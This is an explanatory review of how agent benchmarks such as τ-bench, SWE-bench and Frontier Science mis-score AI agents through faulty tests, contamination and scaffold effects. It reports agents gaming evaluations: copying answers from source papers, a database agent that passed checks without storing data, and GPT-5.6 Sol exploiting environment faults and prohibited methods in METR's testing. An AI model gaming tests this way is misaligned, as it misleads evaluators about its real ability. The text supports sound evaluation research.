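The airline version of τ-bench gives 38% to an agent that does nothing, and it also fails a lot of good work. Kirgis and colleagues studied the records of 13 agents, including ones based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where more capable agents did relatively badly. These tasks are a good place to look for faults, because if the answer key breaks the rules, the agents that follow the rules best will fail most often. After models acting as judges did a first pass, the researchers checked the tasks by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50.

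In nine tasks, the expected actions conflict with the airline's policy. Several require the agent to cancel a booking when the policy forbids it, so an agent that correctly refuses gets 0. Another eight have ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. One mentions a "wasted" certificate without explaining what that means. The last eight have errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changes the price but not the cabin.

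When the researchers dropped these 25 tasks, the agents' mean pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A mean of 20.8% over 50 tasks is equivalent to passing 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% of the remaining 25 is 10. The dropped tasks therefore contributed only about 0.4, so their mean pass^5 was under 2%.

Dropping tasks that agents almost never pass raises the average whether those tasks are unfair or just hard. Evidence that they are unfair has to come from the faults in the individual tasks. The new average also doesn't show how the agents would do on repaired versions of the 25 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark understated the agents' ability by nearly half, which is right only if the repaired tasks would be about as hard as the others.

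The list of faults has some independent support, because a team at Amazon had already flagged 24 airline tasks, and 20 of them are among the 25. The two teams disagreed about nine tasks, so "half" is partly a matter of judgement, but the 20 tasks on both lists still make up 40% of the benchmark.

### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench's tests

The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests were checking that a particular fix worked, and had no reason to anticipate all the ways someone else's fix might be wrong.

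*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. The task required a function that fits a curve to data even when some values are missing. The original test removes values from both the x and y columns. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns ended up with different lengths. It passed the test but would crash if only one column had a missing value.

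To find more wrong patches that had passed, researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on passing patches, and manually reviewed any whose results differed from those of the original fix. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. They also fixed the software that reads the test results, which mishandled test names that ran over two lines. This exposed more wrong patches, bringing the total on Verified to 169.

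Zhu and colleagues cite this work when they state that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect. The original result is that 11 entries, or 24.4%, changed rank, which implies that there were about 45 entries. Part of the change is due to the repaired software rather than the extra tests. A change of rank can also be very small. For instance, the agent in second place moved into a tie for first.

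*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with some of the same researchers, found a much bigger problem. The researchers used a language model to write tests for code that the original tests had missed. They then had it produce deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and wrote further tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches that the top 30 agents had submitted to Verified. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and all 30 agents changed rank. The leader's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

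Some of these patches are wrong only by a strict standard. One task, from the web framework Django, involves passing a database password to another program that accepts only text, so the original fix converts the password first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion but passed the original test, which used a password that was already text. The new test uses one that isn't. The omission is a real bug, but it doesn't affect anyone whose password is stored as text. Most of the rejected patches seem to have more serious problems, though. When the researchers examined 100 of them, they attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

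Stricter tests can also reject more correct work. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests was tied too closely to the original fix, and the researchers had to correct those tests by hand. When they left those 53 tasks as they were and relied on the other new tests, scores still fell by an average of 11.2 points.

Sometimes a patch can't be judged correct or incorrect because the instructions allow more than one reading. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. In two of these tasks, a stricter test based on the reference solution rejected every audited attempt without exposing a defect in any of them. Such tasks need clearer instructions, because a stricter test would only enforce an arbitrary choice between readings.

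### Correct patches that SWE-bench Verified rejects

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported.

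The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests require implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one task is to make the code-checking tool Pylint show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue description, so a working fix that uses another name fails before the tests start. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that isn't in the issue description. One change to SymPy fixed three issues, and the task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

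The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one of the main reasons a strong model fails, so the rate is probably higher there than in the other tasks. As the table of error rates shows, a grader that makes few mistakes overall can still cause a large share of a good agent's failures. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16.4% of the full 500 are faulty. It did not examine the other 362. Few of those can have tests that reject nearly all correct fixes, since o3 solved them consistently, but some could have tests that accept bad fixes.

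Even 16.4% is well above an earlier estimate by Brand and Denain (2025), who put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the five had solved gave 10%.

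If 35% of difficult tasks are faulty, Epoch AI's estimate of 10%, or 50 tasks, implies about 143 difficult tasks, almost the same number as OpenAI audited. So the two estimates differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers found faults in 59% of their difficult tasks, while Brand and Denain found them in 35% of theirs. OpenAI had many more people review each task, and Epoch AI's figure rests on 40 inspections. OpenAI's 16% is therefore more credible as a minimum than Epoch AI's 10% is as a maximum, even though Brand and Denain tried to judge strictly to avoid underestimating the problem.

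Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks instead of selecting tasks by failure. They gave the text of each issue and its tests to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. They counted a task as overspecified if both models answered no, which was the case for 117 tasks (23%).

On tasks where earlier evidence had settled the answer, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. The grader model also applies to auditors. With α = 0.04 and β = 0.11, the corrected share is (0.234 − 0.04)/0.85, or about 23%, almost the same as before because the wrong flags and the misses nearly cancel. But the tasks with known answers were clear cases, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

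Agents sometimes pass overspecified tests. On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the other tasks. An agent can guess the detail that the test expects, infer it from the surrounding code, or remember the published fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, and suspected that the model had remembered the fixes.

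To check whether failing patches were correct, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the test requirements that the issues didn't justify, then reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Some increase was inevitable because looser tests accept more patches. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and several of those they inspected had missed a case that the original test was right to check. If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. They treat this as an upper limit.

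The same benchmark therefore shows evidence of large errors in both directions, and we can use the grader model to roughly estimate their joint effect. The top 30 submissions averaged about 74%. Suppose that the patches rejected by the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS*, worth 14.6 points, were all wrong, and that the patches restored by the looser tests, worth 8.9 points (1,331 patches across 30 submissions of 500 tasks each), were all correct. True success would then be about 68%, only 6 points below the reported average. But the grader would accept about 45% of wrong patches (α) and reject about 13% of correct ones (β), so a real gap of 10 points between two agents would appear as a gap of about 4.

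Both adjustments are probably too large, and the two studies may not have used the same 30 submissions, so these figures shouldn't be taken as estimates of the true error rates. They show that a benchmark can give a nearly correct average score while distinguishing poorly between agents. The rankings also support this, since all 30 agents changed rank under the stricter tests, and 28 of 30 would if every newly passing patch counted.

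### SWE-bench Pro: recommendation, retraction and repair

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Its tasks usually require larger changes, and each comes with a written list of requirements, which should have made unfair tests less common.

The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *swe bench pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. It reported that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task asks for a way to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplies one. The post also described a test that requires a wrong answer. A project called flipt had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The project later fixed this, but the benchmark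 uses the earlier tests, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts for all 731 tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered those 286. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers examined each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

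This figure is easier to interpret than the 59.4% for Verified, because the filter covered the whole benchmark. But neither review included the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so the count excludes any faults the filter missed.

Models can also pass broken tasks. The best score on Pro had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have weak tests, which make them easier to pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the review by AI agents, the largest disagreement between the two. Other broken tasks are unfair, but an agent can still pass them by guessing or remembering what the tests check for. Adding 30 points to a model's score therefore wouldn't correct for the broken tasks.

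The benchmark's makers responded with a revision in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. It also sorted the tasks by main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Rejects correct work |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects correct work |
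| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Rejects correct work |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | Accepts wrong work |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Makes the task easier |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The makers repaired or removed 66% of the benchmark's tasks. This isn't comparable with OpenAI's figure, which is less than half as large, because OpenAI counted tasks it considered broken, while the makers counted every task they changed. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that control grading, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of all of a project's tests. Many of those tasks may already have been giving the right result most of the time.

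Other repairs clearly changed results. One task involves listing the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No agent in the makers' earlier runs had solved the task. Once the instructions mentioned removing the ".app" ending, all five systems in the comparison solved it. In another case, the old grading software couldn't apply its tests if the agent had edited a file that the tests also changed, even when a correct solution required that edit. Two models had lost 44 runs between them to this kind of conflict.

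Dan and colleagues left the hidden tests almost untouched and changed the instructions to match them. They gave each new instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept it only if the engineer's code passed. This is good evidence that the repaired tasks are fair, but it doesn't show that the tests are strong enough. They mostly removed the tasks whose tests they had identified as too weak. One such task, also from flipt, is to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. Its tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

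On the revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. Each task is solved by at least one system, so few if any of the tests are impossible to pass. This addresses the rejection of correct work (β) but not the acceptance of wrong work (α). *SWE-ABS* applied stricter tests to 150 tasks from the original Pro, and scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points. The revision removed 33 tasks because of inadequate tests and added a single check to one other. Unless those changes removed most of the weakness in the tests, some of the patches counted as correct in the 99.4% are probably wrong.

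## Leaked answers and unintended routes to success

Hidden tests should pass any patch that fixes the bug, whether the agent diagnosed the bug, remembered the published fix from training or looked the fix up during the run. So even if the tests grade every patch correctly, a high score doesn't show that the agents diagnosed the bugs themselves.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is hard to avoid when a benchmark consists of public code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared six bug-fixing benchmarks with The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. The collection includes more than 85% of the projects the benchmarks draw on, and more than half of the benchmarks' fixes were still present in those projects' code.

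When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it found that GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. To test whether the models remembered the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them about each one. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, fix and tests, and it could adapt its approach over 15 turns to draw out details. After each turn, a judging model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

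The published examples vary in strength. Gemini, given only the ID of a task about checking usernames, reproduced details of both the description and the fix, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized them. GPT-5.2 saw part of a title about a missing username and wrote a fix that also covers a missing password, as the original fix does. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, but the fix deleted those lines, so an agent working on the task can already see them and gains little from remembering them.

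Models also guess well, so a test of whether they have memorised a benchmark needs a comparison with material from outside it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models gave correct file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

OpenAI found contamination in all three models. It did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, or compare scores on those tasks with scores on the rest, so its test does not measure how much scores are inflated. It still concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training.

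Its best evidence that memory helps a model pass is a Django task whose tests require a parameter that the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. But this pass doesn't necessarily overstate the model's ability, because without the memory it might have written a working fix that the tests wrongly rejected.

### How much contamination raises scores

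Wu and colleagues tried to measure how much leaked answers inflate scores by removing tasks whose answers had probably leaked. They first tested whether a model had seen a project by asking it to complete distinctive snippets of the project's code. Then they checked whether the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. They tried the method on three open models with known training data, where it ranked the leaked fix as more suspicious in about 90% of pairs of one leaked and one unleaked fix.

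On SWE-bench Verified, this filter left 149 or 174 of the 500 tasks, depending on the model's cutoff date. The scores of the top ten systems on the October 2025 leaderboard fell by between 5.2% and 11.8% of their original values.

Some of that fall occurred because the remaining tasks are harder, not because of memory. Tasks that would take a person one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the 174 remaining tasks. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. If its success rate at each level of difficulty had stayed the same, the harder mix alone would have lowered its score to 76.3%. Leaked answers could therefore explain only about 1.6 of the 4.1 points. For the system with the largest fall, from 70.4% to 62.1%, the harder mix accounts for about 3 of the 8 points.

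Wu and colleagues also found that scores on the one-to-four-hour tasks fell by 20% or more for each of the top ten systems, and inferred that models rely more on memory for harder bugs. But only 21 or 25 of these tasks remained, so the fall amounts to about two tasks per system. The overall effect was 42.5% for 2023 models and 5.2% for 2025 models. They attribute the difference to newer models being better at fixing bugs they haven't seen. That seems likely, although the harder mix of tasks would also hurt weaker models more.

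Their filter identifies fixes that a model could have learned, whether or not it remembers them. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic instead looked for signs of memorisation in the models' patches. A Claude-based auditor compared each patch with the original fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorised that fix, discounting similarities that any competent solver would produce. Anthropic then dropped every task flagged for any of the models it compared.

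At its reference setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview had originally led the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 percentage points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on the multilingual version. Removing the flagged tasks narrowed these leads by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation that the auditor could detect explains only a minority of each. This doesn't show how much memorisation inflates either model's score, because inflation shared by both models would cancel out in the comparison. The auditor could also miss cases where a model remembered the idea behind a fix but wrote different code.

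A model can also show both memory and ability in the same run. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original fix at the end.

A more direct test is to change a question so that the remembered answer is wrong. Anthropic did this with 100 questions from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. Most of CharXiv's questions and answers were in Mythos Preview's training data, yet the model scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, as did two competitors' models. By contrast, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites a re-created school mathematics test on which accuracy dropped by up to 8%. Finding a test in the training data is therefore a reason to measure whether scores are inflated, but it doesn't show that they are. Altering an agent's task is harder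 than altering a question about a chart, because the code, the tests and the reference solution all have to change together.

### Answers found during the run

An agent with web access can find benchmark answers that its model never saw in training. *Autonomous Research Agents* calls this search-time contamination and warns that it can affect even benchmarks that were clean when built.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats leaked answers as one case of a wider problem. The paper says a benchmark has *protocol validity* if agents can't succeed without the ability it is meant to test. The protocol includes the scoring and everything an agent can see, change or get feedback from. A benchmark with good tasks and a correct grader still lacks protocol validity if another part of the protocol lets agents succeed without that ability.

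They describe such a failure as a sequence of three steps. First, the protocol exposes a shortcut, such as a published answer, a file that should have been hidden, a predictable pattern in generated tasks, feedback that gives away the target, or a fault in the scoring. Then the agent uses the shortcut. Finally, the benchmark gives misleading credit by counting the result as evidence of the intended ability.

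To show that a leaked answer made a score misleading, an auditor needs evidence that the agent found the answer, used it in its submission and got credit for it. The score isn't misleading if the agent reads a hidden file but doesn't use it, or copies an exposed answer but gets no credit. A score can also be misleading without the agent using a leaked answer, as when a faulty scoring system gives full marks to an empty submission. The agent needn't break any rule either, since searching the web and reading files are often normal parts of the job.

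Shao and colleagues measure the size of the problem with the gap

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. Calculating G requires a fair comparison, such as a second run after someone has removed the shortcut. Without one, an auditor can show that a score is misleading but not by how much.

HackDetect, a detector built for the study, searched 2,385 traces (records of agents' runs) from 15 benchmarks for shortcuts. A filter picks out suspicious events, and GPT-5.5 then judges whether the evidence shows that the agent was exposed to a shortcut, used it and received credit for the result. Further checks confirm that the events and files GPT-5.5 cites exist. The table groups the results.

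| Benchmark | Traces | Flagged | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | Successful runs only |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | Not chosen as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7% | Chosen as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 10.8% | Chosen as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench, WildClawBench | 242 | 5.7% to 9.4% | Chosen as suspicious |
| FrontierSWE, NL2Repo-Bench, DeepSWE | 257 | 4.5% to 9.5% | Not chosen as suspicious |
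| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 300 | 1.0% | Not chosen as suspicious |
| MLS-Bench Lite and four internal test suites | 820 | 0% | Not chosen as suspicious |

Frontier Science is a set of scientific research tasks from OpenAI. In most of the flagged runs, the agent found the paper that the task came from and copied its solution. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did this at similar rates. Together they made 960 attempts and passed 494, or 51%. The detector did not flag 163 of those passes, which are 17% of all attempts. If the detector was right about every run, the success rate without shortcuts would be between 17% and 51%, since the agents might have solved some of the flagged tasks without the paper.

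These rates don't apply to agent benchmarks in general. Frontier Science accounts for 331 of the 431 flagged traces, and the rate across all the other benchmarks is 5.3%. Even that average means little, because it combines traces chosen for looking suspicious with traces that weren't. The rates also depend on what the agents could access. An agent without web access can't look up a paper, so the same science tasks might have produced few flags in a closed environment. Four of the five sets with no flagged traces are internal suites, whose answers are less likely to be online.

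The detector also makes mistakes. Shao and colleagues labelled 53 Frontier Science traces by hand and found that the agent had copied the answer from the source in 38, derived it in 12 and recalled it from memory in 3. The detector flagged 29 of the copied answers and 2 of the derived ones. Its precision was 0.94 (29 of 31 flags were correct) and its recall was 0.76 (it caught 29 of 38 copied answers). It flagged fewer runs in this sample than had copied answers, so the 67% may be too low.

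The detector achieved its precision of 0.94 on a set of runs where most had used a shortcut. If only 5% of runs had, and the detector still flagged 2 out of every 12 honest ones, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. It clearly doesn't flag honest runs that often everywhere, since it flagged none of 820 traces in the last row of the table. But a fair share of the flags behind the low rates in the middle of the table could still be false.

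Shao and colleagues had a usable comparison for only five cases. The gap G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00, on a scale with a maximum score of 1.

| Case | Source of the shortcut | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Credit for an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | Fault in the scoring | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Revealing feedback | 0.835 |
| Test built by Shao and colleagues | Predictable pattern in generated data | 0.621 |
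| Frontier Science | Published answers | 0.447 |

The two cases in EdgeBench were found while the benchmark was being built, and Shao and colleagues set up the fourth case deliberately. The Frontier Science figure compares an average of 0.850 for runs that closely matched the source paper with an average of 0.403 for the remaining runs.

These gaps show how much a shortcut can matter when an agent uses it. The effect on a benchmark's overall score also depends on how often agents use the shortcut. If they used it in 5% of runs and G averaged 0.8 in those runs, it would inflate the overall score by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

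### The database that stopped storing data

Computer scientists at Berkeley found a shortcut of this kind while using agents to build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a name and return it on request. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made no progress for about 12 rounds and then produced a database roughly six times faster on a standard speed test. The database passed every correctness check, but a reviewer who was surprised by the gain read the code and found that it no longer stored the values. The test's values followed a pattern, so the database kept just enough information to recalculate each one when asked.

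Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, told the story at a conference this autumn (Lorica 2026, *One question I'd ask every team building agents*). *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues 2026), a later paper from the same group, uses it to distinguish two faults. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that the database must store whatever values users give it, because nobody thought it needed saying. The *model gap* is the difference between test conditions and real ones ("model" here means a model of the environment). In this case, real users save values that no program could recalculate.

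Krentsel and colleagues argue that fixing one fault wouldn't necessarily fix the other. If a written rule required the database to store its values, the test's values would still be predictable, so the same database would pass unless someone also checked that it followed the rule. Unpredictable values would stop this shortcut, since the database would have to store them to return them correctly. But they wouldn't reveal other unstated requirements, such as keeping the data after a crash. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend both unpredictable values and further checks, such as restarting the database to see whether the data is still there.

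A mathematical proof that the software meets its written requirements under the assumed conditions wouldn't close either gap.

### Whether success by any route shows ability

One objection is that an agent that finds a shortcut has still shown ability. Good programmers look for existing fixes before writing their own, and good scientists read the literature. If an employer cares only that the work gets done, marking these runs as failures would underrate the agent.

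An agent that succeeds by finding a leaked answer or taking another unintended route has shown some ability, such as skill at searching, but this success supports a prediction about deployment only if the same route will exist there. A company with a newly discovered bug usually can't look up the fix, and a scientist with an open question can't find a paper that answers it.

Some shortcuts also exist in real work. According to *Cross-Context Verification*, Aleithan and colleagues (2024) found that for about a third of successful SWE-bench patches, the issue's text or comments already contained the solution. Real users often suggest fixes when they report bugs, so using such a suggestion may be realistic, but success this way is little evidence of whether the agent can diagnose a bug.

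Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction. Another of their agents built a database whose design relied on a regularity in the test's record numbers and would have failed on most real data. They advise removing the regularity from the test unless the intended deployment also has it. If it does, they would add the regularity to the written task description, and the design would then count as legitimate specialisation.

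A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a shortcut exists for a share r of the jobs in deployment, and the agent uses it whenever it can. Its expected score there is

r × S_exploit + (1 − r) × S_intended = S_exploit − (1 − r)G

A benchmark on which the shortcut always works therefore overstates performance by (1 − r)G. If we take the two Frontier Science averages as the scores with and without a published answer, an agent would score 0.85 where every question has a published answer, about 0.63 where half do, and 0.45 where a tenth do.

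A route to success also has to be acceptable to the people who want the work done. An agent could speed up a real database by dropping some of the requests it receives, but no customer would want that. The problem here is the requirement gap rather than unrealistic test conditions, because the same route exists in deployment.

How evaluators count these runs can change the result greatly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it discarded them, the estimate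 was 71 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because several of the long tasks had no data left. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks properly, which may be false for some. Counting them as successes assumes that similar shortcuts will be available and acceptable in real work. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but loses some of the tasks that best distinguish strong models. Evaluators would have to remove the shortcuts and rerun the tasks to find out what the model can do without them.

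## How the scaffold, the budget and run-to-run variation shape the score

A score depends on more than the model, even when agents take no shortcuts and the grader makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues write the score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c is the scaffold and j is the grader. A leaderboard typically fixes one scaffold and one grader and lists the scores, leaving readers to attribute any difference to the models.

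That reading holds only if the model makes the decisions the benchmark is meant to test and the grader gives better work a higher score. If a benchmark is meant to test how agents recover from errors but the scaffold automatically repeats every failed request, the score can't show how the model would have handled the failure, even with a perfect grader. The decision also has to distinguish one model from another. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model's only choice was whether to retry a faulty page or skip it, and no model skipped a page in any of 120 runs.

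When the scaffold makes the decisions, the benchmark's makers can either let the model make them instead or report the score as a result for the whole system. A system score is useful to a company buying a finished agent, but less useful to someone who wants to put the same model in a different scaffold.

### A script that nearly matched two frontier models

Zhang and colleagues arrived at these conditions by auditing their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which simulates a service that publishes trade statistics. The agent has to download every page of a dataset, remove duplicates and summary rows, retry when the service fails, and submit the cleaned records with a description and a log. On the published leaderboard, the language models Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

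The scaffold retried, removed duplicates, fetched the remaining pages and submitted the result, while the model only filled in a few blanks, such as which query to run. The grader was also faulty, because it never compared the submitted records with the true ones. It checked the number of rows against the number the agent had declared, and it gave credit for logging a retry whether or not the retry recovered any data. An empty submission with a tidy description and log scored 0.648 out of 1. A submission of 2,345 invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records.

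The researchers then built a minimal scaffold that leaves all of these decisions to the model, and a new grader that compares the submission with the true records. The grader uses the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of true records that the agent submitted. To see which fix mattered, they ran seven models five times in each scaffold on a task with duplicated records, and scored every run with both graders.

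In the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files. The original grader gave every model 0.987 and the new grader gave every model 1.000. Repairing the grader alone therefore left the models tied, because it was accurately marking work that the scaffold had done. The minimal scaffold gave these results:

| Model (minimal scaffold) | Original grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
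| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Repairing the scaffold alone separated the models' scores, but some of the difference came from faults in the original grader. It gave four perfect models scores that differed by up to 0.18. It also gave Llama 0.523 for submissions with no correct records, only 0.09 less than GPT-4o's score.

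With both repairs in place, the researchers ran eight models ten times on each of five tasks. The models' average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Llama's zero in the minimal scaffold reflects trouble with copying out and submitting data at least as much as trouble with a faulty service. It submitted empty files there, but collected about 83% of the records when a partly automated scaffold wrote out the data for it. The researchers had to drop another task, which had 750 records, because most of the models could write only 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each record takes about 54 tokens, so these models could write out only about 111 records and could not have scored above 0.26, however good their decisions were. Removing a scaffold's help can therefore add a new obstacle as well as expose the model's ability.

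ComtradeBench is also an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues classified the graders of nine benchmarks, and only ComtradeBench's relied entirely on format and self-reports. It is much more common for the scaffold to influence the score.

### The same model in different scaffolds

τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, and its grader does check the outcome. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in each scaffold on the same 15 retail tasks, once per task. The table shows how many they passed.

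| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured tool calls | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| With worked examples | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Actions only ("act") | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Reasoning before each action ("ReAct") | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o passed 6 tasks instead of 10, which lowered its average reward by 0.267. It tied for first place with "act" but came last with "ReAct". These changes in rank amount to only one or two tasks, though, and when the researchers reran Sonnet with structured tool calls, it passed 13 tasks instead of 11. All three models did worst with "ReAct", which is a more convincing pattern than the changes in rank.

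*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) grouped SWE-bench leaderboard entries by model and by scaffold. The median gap between the best and worst scaffold for the same model was 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points between the best and worst model on the same scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks.

This doesn't establish that scaffolds matter more than models, because the gaps depend on which combinations of model and scaffold people chose to submit. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites another analysis in which models made the larger difference. Scaffolds also change while keeping the same name. One team submitted the same model in the same named scaffold three times, and the submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

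Newer benchmarks show similar gaps between scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a minimal scaffold and 49.6% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. A scaffold can also change how a model works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of CORE-Bench, found that Claude Opus 4.5 read results from images 3% of the time in one scaffold and 62% of the time in another.

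Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared scaffolds more systematically. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in total, at a cost of about $40,000. A scaffold built for CORE-Bench beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons, and a specialised one won 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. A low score from a general-purpose scaffold may understate what the model could do with better tools.

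Some failures had little to do with the model. On three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles didn't necessarily cause every one of those failures, but they are a reason to read the logs before attributing a failure to the model.

### Limits on time, tokens and money

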